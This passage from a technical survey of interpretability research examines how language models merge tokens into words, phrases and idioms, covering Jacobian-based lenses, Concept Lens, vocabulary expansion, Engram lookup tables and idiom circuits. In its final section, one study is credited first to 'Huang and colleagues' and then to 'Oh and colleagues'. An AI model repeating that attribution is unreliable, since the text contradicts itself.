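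*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) adapted the method to test how models track which pronoun belongs to which person. It found a small set of concept-copying heads whose removal caused large, consistent drops in accuracy. This supports the existence of a separate route, but it provides little evidence about merged groups because English pronouns are usually single tokens.

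### Separating meaning from spelling

A head multiplies a hidden state by two weight matrices, and their product determines what information the head can pass on. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up these products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b to get one matrix, and built a second from the top 80 token heads. Multiplying a hidden state by the first matrix extracts what the concept heads would read from it.

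They tested both matrices on analogies. For example, they took the hidden states at the ends of "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece" and "She travelled to China", calculated Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether the nearest word was "Beijing". With the concept matrix, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as prompting the model with five examples.

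The token matrix was better for analogies that involve spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either matrix could form the plural of a noun, but only the token matrix worked for verb endings, as in "search" and "searches". Performance held up with only the 256 strongest of the matrices' 4,096 dimensions, so the relevant information seems to occupy a fairly small part of the hidden state.

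A merged representation can therefore hold both a word's spelling and its meaning in the same vector, with different heads reading different parts. Token erasure doesn't rule this out. But the arithmetic shows only what the heads' weights can extract, and the heads may not extract it in a particular text. The study also combined heads from different layers and covered only one model.

### Concepts that the text never mentions

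In all these experiments, the word or name appeared in the input. A model may also have to infer a concept that the input doesn't name, for example when asked what surrounds an object whose gravity traps light. Inferring that the object is a black hole helps the model answer "event horizon". The prompt has no "black hole" tokens to merge, so a unit for the concept would have to come from what the model learned in training.

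*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or **J-lens**, to look for such concepts. The method is based on which words the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if a hidden state changed slightly.

For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state at one position changes the final layer's hidden state at that position and every later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and 1,000 text samples to get a fixed matrix *J* for the layer. To read a hidden state *h*, they calculate

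scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

The method multiplies the hidden state by *J*, applies the model's usual normalization, multiplies by its output matrix *W*, and turns the results into probabilities. In effect, *J* stands in for all the remaining layers. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves the hidden state unchanged. Averaging matters because a concept's effect in one prompt depends on that prompt's task, while the average captures a more general tendency to output the word.

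When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each vocabulary token has its own direction in the hidden state, so the researchers could replace the "spider" component with an "ant" component, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, a swap made the new answer the model's top choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

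They also tested reuse in different contexts by replacing "France" with "China" in the same way in several prompts. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such tasks, the expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 swaps (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 53%. Success was highest for countries and low for number words, which the J-lens detected only weakly.

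The model doesn't always use a representation that the J-lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the language's name in the hidden states. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens could read "Spanish" in both cases, but only naming the author depended on that representation.

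### Why the J-lens finds "black" instead of "black hole"

The J-lens gets its directions from the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, so it has no direction for a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognize that they belong together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this restriction first among the method's limitations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens output for the black hole prompt includes "black", which could equally belong to "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would get the same vector.

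There are also doubts about the J-lens itself. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, assessed the work publicly at Anthropic's request. His *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is mostly favourable, and he reproduced the core findings on Qwen3.6-27B. But he regards the J-lens as a crude approximation that will miss concepts and produce false positives, and he expects its errors to matter more in interventions than in reading. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that the J-lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions. It might therefore miss a concept that the model uses only in a narrow setting.

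An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium failed. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next token in 33 of 34 layers. This is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues found the same through most of the network in Sonnet 4.5. They judge the J-lens by whether it finds intermediate concepts missing from the model's output, and it did better than the logit lens on that test. In GPT-2, the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is stronger evidence against the method because this task is closer to its purpose. But the experiment didn't test for intermediate concepts, and the models have at most 355 million parameters, so it mainly shows that the method may not work on very small models.

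The J-lens is also weak in early layers. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) changed how the J-lens calculates its matrix, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their **R-lens** treats some parts of the computation as constants to stop errors from building up on the way back through the network. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it found "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. It had no advantage in the smallest models they tested and, like the J-lens, returns only single tokens.

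**Template Lens**, which Gurnee and colleagues also introduced, handles phrases by storing a direction for each entry in a fixed list, so it can't identify phrases outside that list. A version in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of these tools, has about 13,000 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

### How Concept Lens reads phrases

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) replaced the fixed list with candidates that the model generates. Its method, **Concept Lens**, has three steps.

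1. **Propose candidates.** The J-lens or R-lens supplies likely first tokens, such as "black". The model then receives the original text and one of these tokens, with an instruction to complete the concept. Its completions might include "black hole".
2. **Derive a vector.** Each candidate goes into a fixed "carrier" prompt that tells the model to keep the concept in mind and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The researchers average the hidden states over selected tokens in that sentence, after subtracting what is normal for each position. Only the candidate changes between carrier prompts, so what remains should mostly reflect the candidate.
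3. **Score it.** They convert the vector to the layer they want to read, then compare its direction, as seen through the lens, with that of the original hidden state. Phrases and single tokens compete in the same ranking.

They first checked the second step on 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, such as "air" and "port", derived a vector from the carrier prompt, and compared it with the J-lens directions of all 500 intact words. The correct word ranked first 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% when they used only the first piece or the average of both pieces. This shows that the model can turn two pieces into a vector much like the one for the intact word, and that the vector remains readable after the text changes to an unrelated subject.

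The main test used 2,400 clozes, or sentences to complete, each of which hints at a multi-token concept without naming it. A reading counted as correct if the concept was in the top ten at any layer in a middle range fixed in advance. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, and the table shows averages over all five:

| Method | Concept among the candidates | In the top ten | In the top ten when researchers supply the concept |
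|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

When the right phrase is among its candidates, each method succeeds 84% to 88% of the time (the second column divided by the first). Concept Lens does better overall mainly because its candidates include the right phrase more often, even though Gong and colleagues gave Template Lens a list of 38,400 concepts.

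The candidates also make it unclear whether the method detects concepts that the models formed while reading the sentence normally. Given the original text and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases, but they may have formed it only when prompted. Gong and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping each candidate's score separate from how likely the model was to generate it. When they held the candidates fixed and changed only the hidden state, the ranking shifted towards the concept that the new text implied.

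That makes a pure guess unlikely, but a hidden state from a sentence about gravity and trapped light might resemble the vector for "black hole" only because they share a subject. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the clozes have no ground truth for this, since a model may answer one without representing the intended concept.

### Swapping phrases inside the model

If the model uses the phrase's vector, changing it should change the answer. Gong and colleagues tested this with pairs of clozes that ask for the same relation but imply different concepts. In an invented example, one hints at New Zealand and asks for the capital, and the other does the same for Saudi Arabia. The researchers removed the "New Zealand" component from the hidden states, added one for "Saudi Arabia", and checked whether "Riyadh" replaced "Wellington" among the model's ten most likely answers. The ranges cover the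 five models, with J-lens and R-lens versions of Concept Lens combined:

| Change to the hidden state | New answer enters the top ten | New answer enters and old one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens, full swap | 28–61% | 16–59% |
| Concept Lens, add new concept only | 20–58% | 7–55% |
| Concept Lens, remove old concept only | 4–5% | 1–2% |
| Template Lens, full swap | 7–28% | 1–10% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 2–5% | 1–2% |

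The swaps worked best in Llama-3.3-70B and worst in Qwen3.6-27B. Entering the top ten is an easier standard than ranking first, which Gurnee and colleagues required for their single-token swaps. Still, random directions almost never produced the new answer, so the effect depends on the particular phrase.

Removal alone pushed the old answer out of the top ten in 57% to 70% of trials, which suggests that the model had been relying on something in that direction. The random control only covered additions, so it can't show how much damage an equally large removal in another direction would do.

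Adding a concept's vector could also change the answer without later layers using the concept. The vector for "Saudi Arabia" comes from hidden states computed after the model has read the name, so it may already contain related facts, such as the capital. Adding it could then promote "Riyadh" directly, without any later layer looking up the capital. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in their single-token swaps. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the stack of layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers did use the concept to find the answer. The same comparison would be useful for phrases.

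A swap can also succeed when the phrase isn't an item in the model's vocabulary, because the carrier prompt produces a vector for any phrase, however unusual. When Llama-3.1-8B read a puzzle with inconsistent clues, Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements", which is unlikely to be a stored expression. The model may have combined "contradiction" and "statements" while reading the puzzle, or its hidden state may have contained the two ideas separately.

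## Adding phrase storage to a model

If one vector can stand for several tokens, a developer should be able to supply that vector directly so the model doesn't have to compute it. Researchers have tried this by adding new tokens to trained models and by building models with a lookup table for short token sequences. The results also help show how much of their computation ordinary models use for assembling words and phrases.

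### Turning merged words into new tokens

A token needs an input embedding and a row in the output matrix, which lets the model predict it. Kaplan and colleagues derived both for multi-token words from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B:

1. They applied Patchscopes to the hidden states at a word's last token and kept the one from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word. They left out words that the model could not repeat from any layer.
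2. Hidden states and embeddings have different formats, so for each layer they fitted a rotation that turns hidden states into embeddings, and another for the output matrix. They fitted both on tokens already in the vocabulary.
3. They trained two correction matrices, shared by all the new words, on 20 million tokens. The model's original weights stayed frozen.

For comparison, they also built entries by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces and then trained the corrections in the same way. The table shows how often the model's top choice for the next token was correct:

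| Text | Original vocabulary | New entries from merged hidden states | New entries from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

This is a stricter test of replacement than having the model repeat a word, because each vector has to work in ordinary sentences. The averages did much worse, especially in Arabic, so the merged hidden states must contain useful information that a plain average of the pieces lacks.

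The expanded model predicted the added words less well in English. On English Wikipedia, it correctly chose the new whole-word token 17.1% of the time and the word's old first piece another 11.3%, while the original model predicted the first piece 32.2% of the time. In Arabic, the expanded model nearly always chose the new token and matched the original model's accuracy.

The new tokens shortened the test texts by 10.5% to 14.5%. Kaplan and colleagues picked the words from those same texts, so the new tokens would probably shorten other texts less.

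### Languages that need many tokens

Shorter sequences matter most for languages that tokenizers split into many small pieces. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for English, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. Hindi needs over four times as many as English. The extra tokens make the same content slower and more expensive to process.

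The usual remedy is to continue byte-pair encoding on text in the new language, which adds the most frequent combinations of tokens. Mehta and colleagues instead used Kaplan and colleagues' method, adding words that the model could already merge. In five languages whose words are heavily split, this gave a better trade-off between length and accuracy. It did so even with plain averages as the starting embeddings, so the choice of words matters in itself. But byte-pair encoding also adds fragments of words, so part of the advantage may come from adding whole words, whether or not the model could already merge them.

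Across 14 languages, embeddings from merged hidden states worked best for most non-Latin scripts, with gains of about 20 points over other starting values in several languages. Averages worked best for languages in Latin script. The merged hidden states also worked poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Māori, presumably because a model trained on little text in a language forms few good merged representations for it.

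Mehta and colleagues also found that models often merge a word in stages. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes returned "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" in the fifth. This agrees with Busigin and Pinter's finding that middle pieces pass information along. It also shows that a decodable string isn't always a lexical unit, since "Lay" means nothing within "Layla".

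Their own method, FragMend, also adds these intermediate pieces to the vocabulary. From the same 1,000 training texts, it found two to three times as many entries, and it raised token efficiency by up to threefold in languages such as Burmese. Compared with adding only whole words, it did not reduce accuracy in Gujarati, Hindi or Serbian, but reduced it slightly in Odia and Burmese.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

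Unlike new tokens, a lookup table adds information about the latest tokens inside the network, without changing the input sequence. The best-known design is Engram. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and Peking University introduced it in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*.

They motivate it with a Patchscopes example from earlier work. At "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", a model's hidden state decodes as a country in layers 1 to 3, as a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and as Diana herself only in layer 6. Cheng and colleagues argue that recognizing a fixed name shouldn't take that many layers. At each position, Engram works as follows:

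1. It compresses the token ids. Tokenizers give "Apple" and "apple" different ids, and Engram maps such variants to one id. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It hashes the last two tokens and the last three. The compressed vocabulary still allows about 10 billion pairs and nearly a quadrillion triples, too many to give each its own row. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns a sequence into a row number, makes sequences share rows. Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, so two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others.
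3. It looks up the 16 rows and joins them into one vector, *e*. Training sets the values in the rows, as it does for ordinary embeddings.
4. It scales the result with a gate that depends on the current hidden state, *h*.

The gate is a number between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(norm(*h*) · norm(*W*ₖ*e*) / √*d*)

Here *W*ₖ is a learned matrix, *d* is the length of the hidden state, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies a second learned projection of *e* by the gate, mixes in results from a few earlier positions, and adds the total to the residual stream. If the hidden state and the entry are unrelated, their dot product is 0 and the gate is 0.5, which only halves the projection. The gate approaches 0 only when the two point in clearly opposed directions.

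A table like this can supply an interaction directly. The vector for "green hand" doesn't have to be the sum of anything stored for "green" and "hand", so the model doesn't need a neuron to detect the pair.

### The comparison at equal size

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues trained two such models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion per token. One had 72 selectable experts per layer. The other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30.

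| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The last row shows results after a further round of training on long texts. Reasoning gained more than factual knowledge, although a table of phrases might be expected to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues say this is because the early layers no longer have to rebuild fixed patterns, which leaves more layers for harder work and more attention for distant text.

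Two measurements support these claims. The logit lens showed that predictions in the early layers were closer to the final prediction when the model had Engram. The second measurement, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of hidden states by checking whether inputs with similar states in one set also have similar states in the other. At the last tokens of names, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to roughly layer 12 of the model without Engram.

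Neither measurement shows that the early layers have stopped merging tokens. The table might store which token tends to follow "by the", and this alone would bring early predictions closer to the final one. The CKA comparison also used the ends of names, where the table probably helps most.

In a 12-layer model, adding a single table lowered the prediction error most at layer 2 and helped less the deeper it was placed. This may be because ordinary layers merge phrases early, so a table placed after them saves less of that work.

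### What opens the gate, and what fails without the table

In sample texts, the gate opened strongly at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", set phrases such as "By the way", and Chinese expressions, including the one for the "Four Great Inventions". But the model computes eight gates per token, and Cheng and colleagues showed the ones that best matched meaningful patterns. They say that some of the others are not interpretable.

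Switching off the table in the trained model hurt factual recall most. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, compared with 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues caution that the model was never trained without the table, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change.

DeepSeek has since built Engram into a released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its two Engram modules hold 196 billion parameters and also cover four-token sequences. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that setting every row to zero lowers this model's score by 36.8 points on PopQA, about 70% of its accuracy, and by 8 to 14 points on three other tests. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a smaller but similar table, loses 12.9 points on PopQA, about a third of its accuracy.

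These losses are large even though Engram raised the PopQA score by only 0.2 points in the equal-size comparison. This is probably because a model with a table stores many facts there that an ordinary model stores elsewhere. The losses after removing the table therefore show where the model stores facts, but give little indication of how many the table added.

### Does the benefit come from stored phrases?

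Engram's benefit may not come from storing phrases, since entries that store nothing about a phrase also improve models. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such entries without any training. Each entry is the average of the existing embeddings of the last two or three tokens, and its gate is the cosine similarity between that average and the hidden state, with negative values set to 0. Adding these entries to six already trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised their average scores over ten benchmarks by 0.98 to 1.72 points.

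The average for "Princess of Wales" contains only information from its separate tokens, so these gains can't come from stored phrases. Factual recall barely changed, and PopQA scores rose by at most 0.3 points. The largest gain, 6.56 points, was on a set of 198 four-option questions where the original model scored 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Qu and colleagues suggest that the averages work because they resemble the model's hidden states. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for averages from shuffled positions. But each average includes the current token's embedding, which is also part of the residual stream, so some resemblance would appear even if the earlier tokens contributed nothing. Shuffling only the earlier tokens would be a better control for both the similarity and the benchmark scores.

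*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes each table entry to a weighted mixture of vectors from a shared dictionary, with a separate gate for each part. For "the bank", the gates could let the financial part through while blocking the riverside part.

In a model with 340 million parameters, plus a billion more in its table, FactorEngram lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.19 to 21.29. The paper's version of Engram reached 22.29. Without its entries for single tokens, FactorEngram's perplexity was 22.74, so most of its improvement depended on entries that involve no phrase. In a larger model with a billion parameters, perplexity was almost the same with either table as without one.

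*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks up hidden states instead of token ids. It turns the hidden state into a string of bits and divides the string into groups of four. Each group can take 16 values, and the module looks up the group's values at the last two or three positions. A group has only 4,096 possible triples, so a huge number of phrases share each row. The table evidently helps even without a separate entry for each phrase, since models with Lngram averaged 52.88 on five benchmarks, compared with 52.25 for Engram and 51.46 for experts alone.

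The contents of the entries still affect performance. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) filled a table with merged representations from another model. They ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on three million frequent sequences of two to four tokens and stored the hidden state at each sequence's last token. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with this frozen table averaged 53.86 on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.43 for Engram and 51.95 for a model with experts alone.

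A merged representation can therefore be useful even to a different model, which needs only a learned projection and a gate to use it. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is much larger than the models that received its vectors, so the vectors may also carry knowledge that those models would not have learned themselves. When the vectors came from GLM-4.7-Flash instead, many were nearly identical, and a smaller model gained only 0.2 points over experts alone.

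### Does a table save layers?

In the most direct test, Zheng and colleagues cut their model with Lngram from 24 layers to 23. It still averaged 52.07, above the 51.46 of the 24-layer model without a table, but it scored lower on MMLU and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The MMLU scores mean little, because both models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison also lacks a 23-layer model without the table, so it doesn't show how much removing a layer lowers the score by itself.

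The evidence on where to place the table is mixed. *FactorEngram* reports the best results in the middle of a 24-layer model, at layers 10 and 12, whereas Engram worked best near the start. If a table helped mainly by doing work that the first few layers would otherwise do, it shouldn't work best after them. The studies used different architectures, and *FactorEngram* gave weight to finding items in long texts, while the Engram comparison used prediction error. The best place for a table may therefore depend on which ability is measured.

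*Memory Grafting* provides a different kind of evidence about which layers represent phrases. Vectors from around layer 6 of the Qwen model helped most, and those from deeper layers could make predictions worse. This fits the idea that models represent phrases in fairly early layers and do other computation in later ones.

### What a helpful table implies about ordinary models

Ordinary models probably use some of their early layers for fixed local patterns. The equal-size comparison and the success of early placement both suggest this, and it is consistent with the patching experiments, in which models took several layers to merge a word's pieces. It is less certain how much of Engram's benefit comes from relieving those layers of this work, since averages of embeddings and entries for single tokens can also help.

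Engram's tables can approximate any function of the last two or three tokens, however an ordinary model computes it. The layers they save therefore can't settle the dispute over whether an ordinary model's MLPs retrieve words from table-like entries or compose them. Suppose an ordinary model combines "walk" and "ed" by a general rule for the past tense. A table could hold the result for "walked", "talked" and every other common verb, and it would save as many layers as it would if the model had memorized each form.

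Removing the table can't settle it either, because the model in that experiment learned to rely on the table. Vocabulary expansion is more relevant, since its vectors come from models trained without a table. It shows that an ordinary model can produce a vector that works as a word, but not how the model does so.

These tables also cover only part of what a model has to recognize. Engram looks up unbroken sequences, so the last three words of "spill the beans" and "spill all the beans" lead to different rows. In "the beans that he finally spilled", the two key words are too far apart to share an entry, so the model has to use its ordinary layers to recognize the idiom.

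## Idioms and sentence structure

Idioms are well suited to comparing masking with studies of a model's internals, because researchers have applied both methods to them. "A piece of cake" means something easy, which can't be inferred from the individual words, so a model that understands the idiom must have learned something about the phrase as a whole.

Idioms vary in how much their words contribute to the meaning. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to "reveal" and "beans" to "secrets". Linguists call such idioms decomposable. "Kick the bucket" isn't decomposable, because neither "kick" nor "bucket" corresponds to any part of "die".

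*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), an early study, examined how GPT-2 and BERT models recall an idiom's wording by giving them idioms without the last word, such as "crying over spilt". When a model had memorized the idiom, its earlier layers made "milk" the top-ranked word while its probability stayed low, and later layers raised that probability. Setting most of the MLP's updates to zero often changed the answer when done in early layers but rarely when done in upper ones. However, a model could supply "milk" without representing what the expression means.

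### Do the words of an idiom interact more?

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, applied the Shapley-Taylor index to pairs of tokens in GPT-2, which reads left to right, and BERT-base, a masked model that reads in both directions. The inputs were Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens. An automatic tagger marked strong multiword expressions, such as "close call", whose words change their meaning, and weak ones, such as "near miss", whose words keep their meaning but often occur together.

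In both models, pairs within an expression interacted more than the average pair at the same distance, and pairs in strong expressions interacted more than pairs in weak ones. The second result matters because words that often occur together might interact for that reason alone. Singhvi and colleagues plausibly conclude that meaning causes the difference, but they matched the pairs only by distance, so strong expressions might also differ from weak ones in how common or predictable they are.

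Interaction strength isn't a reliable sign of merging, either. In an appendix to their 2024 preprint, Singhvi and colleagues measured pairs of tokens from the same word in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model. In English, German and Turkish, these pairs interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general. They suggest that the rest of a word makes a missing piece easy to guess, so masking the piece removes little information. If XLM-RoBERTa merges the pieces of words in its early layers, as many left-to-right models do, then tokens can form one unit inside a model even when their measured interaction is weak.

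### Distance and grammar

In both models, the interaction between two tokens weakened steadily with the distance between them and with the pair's distance from the word being predicted. The models therefore treat distant text more like an unordered collection of words.

Singhvi and colleagues studied grammar separately by measuring syntactic distance, the number of grammatical links between two words in a parsed sentence. In "the keys to the old cabinet are rusty", "keys" and "are" are five positions apart but only one link apart, because "keys" is the subject of "are". They compared word pairs with the same positions to test whether grammatically closer words interact more.

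In GPT-2, tokens that are syntactically closer interact slightly more. The correlations between syntactic distance and interaction were all negative, from about −0.05 to −0.09. In BERT, they ranged from −0.09 to 0.04, with no consistent direction. The paper calls the GPT-2 correlation strong, but even a rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank.

Earlier versions of the study reached different conclusions. The first, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, was a workshop paper.

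| Version | Stronger interactions within idioms | Effect of syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | both models, more in left-to-right ones | in masked models |
| 2024 preprint | BERT at all distances, GPT-2 only at larger ones | both models, stronger in BERT |
| 2025 publication | both models at all distances | consistent in GPT-2, mixed in BERT |

Between the preprint and the publication, the researchers shortened the inputs from 50 tokens to 20. The publication also describes averaging over many sampled contexts. Either change could have affected the results. The idiom effect appears in some form in both versions, but the grammar effect appears in one type of model in the preprint and in the other type in the publication, so the claim about grammar is much less secure.

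There is also evidence that interaction scores don't always recover grammar. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) trained models to perfectly classify strings from an artificial grammar, so the researchers knew which rules the scores should reveal. Some methods recovered these rules, but only in particular configurations.

### What pair scores miss in a four-word idiom

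An index for pairs can't show whether an idiom works as one group or as several overlapping pairs. Suppose one model recognizes "a piece of cake" only when all four words are present, which raises its score for "easy" by 1. Another model has a separate interaction of 1/6 for each of the six pairs of words:

| | One four-word interaction | Six pair interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Score with two words visible | 0 | 0.17 |
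| Score with three words visible | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with all four visible | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor score of each pair | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Both models have the same pair scores, but removing "a" eliminates the whole effect in the first model and only half of it in the second. Singhvi and colleagues list as limitations that they measured only pairs and that their results are correlations. Researchers could easily go beyond pairs for a four-word phrase, because 16 masked versions are enough to calculate the four-word Möbius term.

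### How "cake" finds "piece"

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced eight English idioms through the 26 layers of Gemma 2-2B. It used path patching, a finer form of activation patching that replaces the information passing along one connection, such as the one from "piece" to a particular attention head at "cake".

Gomes started with the sentence "That was a piece of cake" and replaced as many connections as possible with their values from a near-synonymous sentence, such as "That was a slice of cake". A connection stayed in the circuit if replacing it noticeably changed how similar the hidden state at "cake" was to the hidden state at the end of "That was easy". Because "slice" keeps the grammar and almost all of the literal meaning, the replacement should mainly remove the figurative meaning. The altered sentences are also ordinary English, which avoids the unnatural inputs that masking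 creates.

By layer 4, the cosine similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered versions. Nearly all the important attention between the idiom's words occurred in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Most of this happened at the last token. This order resembles how models assemble words from pieces, with attention bringing the parts together before the MLP combines them, but Gomes didn't study the MLPs.

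Some attention heads mattered for several idioms, and Gomes calls these "Idiom Heads". The table shows how much similarity to the figurative meaning fell when he patched each of the four main Idiom Heads. A dash means a change of 0.01 or less.

| Idiom | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 1, head 3 | Layer 1, head 5 | Layer 2, head 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – |
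| hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 |
| rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |
| missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 |
| pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 |
| under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 |
| faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |

Head 0 in layer 2 is the clearest case. It has a sizeable effect on six of the eight idioms, but not on "a piece of cake".

These heads seem to detect particular idioms rather than idioms in general. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and it attends most where their dot product is largest. In head 0 of layer 2, the dot products were between 70 and 81 for matching words, such as "bucket" with "kicked", and between 0 and 50 for mismatched words, such as "sack" with "kicked". If the head used one common signal for "part of an idiom", the mismatched products should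 have been high too. Instead, each idiom has its own direction in the space of queries and keys.

The head isn't always specific to an idiom's exact wording. "Buckets" and "pail" matched "kicked" almost as well as "bucket" did, with an average product of 66 compared with 72. But for "faced the music", replacing "music" with "musical" or "songs" reduced the product from 81 to an average of −3.

Gomes reports no comparison with common literal phrases, such as "opened the door", so it's hard to know whether these heads are specific to idioms or link any words that often occur together, like the GPT-2 head that links "Peter" with "Jackson".

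Gomes uses the term **augmented reception** for a further effect, in which early processing makes an idiom's words attend more strongly to each other in later layers. When he replaced "piece" with "chunk", a layer 2 head's key at the earlier word changed, as expected, but so did its query at "cake". Earlier layers must therefore have already brought some information about "piece" to "cake".

Small words can also affect how strongly two other words connect. In "kicked the bucket", replacing "the" with "a" changed the query that "bucket" uses to attend to "kicked". Pair scores can't separate this three-word dependence from ordinary pairwise effects.

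### Competition between two readings

Many idioms, such as "kick the bucket", also have a possible literal meaning. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 245 such idioms in Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, and repeated the main tests on three other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers used unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A figurative reading makes "old" or "sick" likely to come next, while a literal reading makes "angry" or "mad" likely. For each idiom, they chose 20 likely next tokens for each reading and added up their probabilities.

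To find the layers responsible, they replaced one layer's attention or MLP output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 lowered the probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. The MLPs in the first few layers had a similar role. From layer 4 onwards, replacing either output made almost no difference.

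Oh and colleagues also identified 20 attention heads that support the figurative reading, 19 of them in layers 0 to 4. They copied the outputs of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". This raised the figurative probability by 0.17 on average and lowered the literal one by 0.29. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

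This is weaker evidence for stored figurative meanings than it appears. Early MLPs and heads carry information about which words are present, so copying their outputs may only supply the information that the container was a "bucket", from which later layers could derive the idiom's meaning. The random heads also came mostly from later layers, where they were probably less likely to pass on a word's identity. Random heads from layers 0 to 4 would have been a fairer control.

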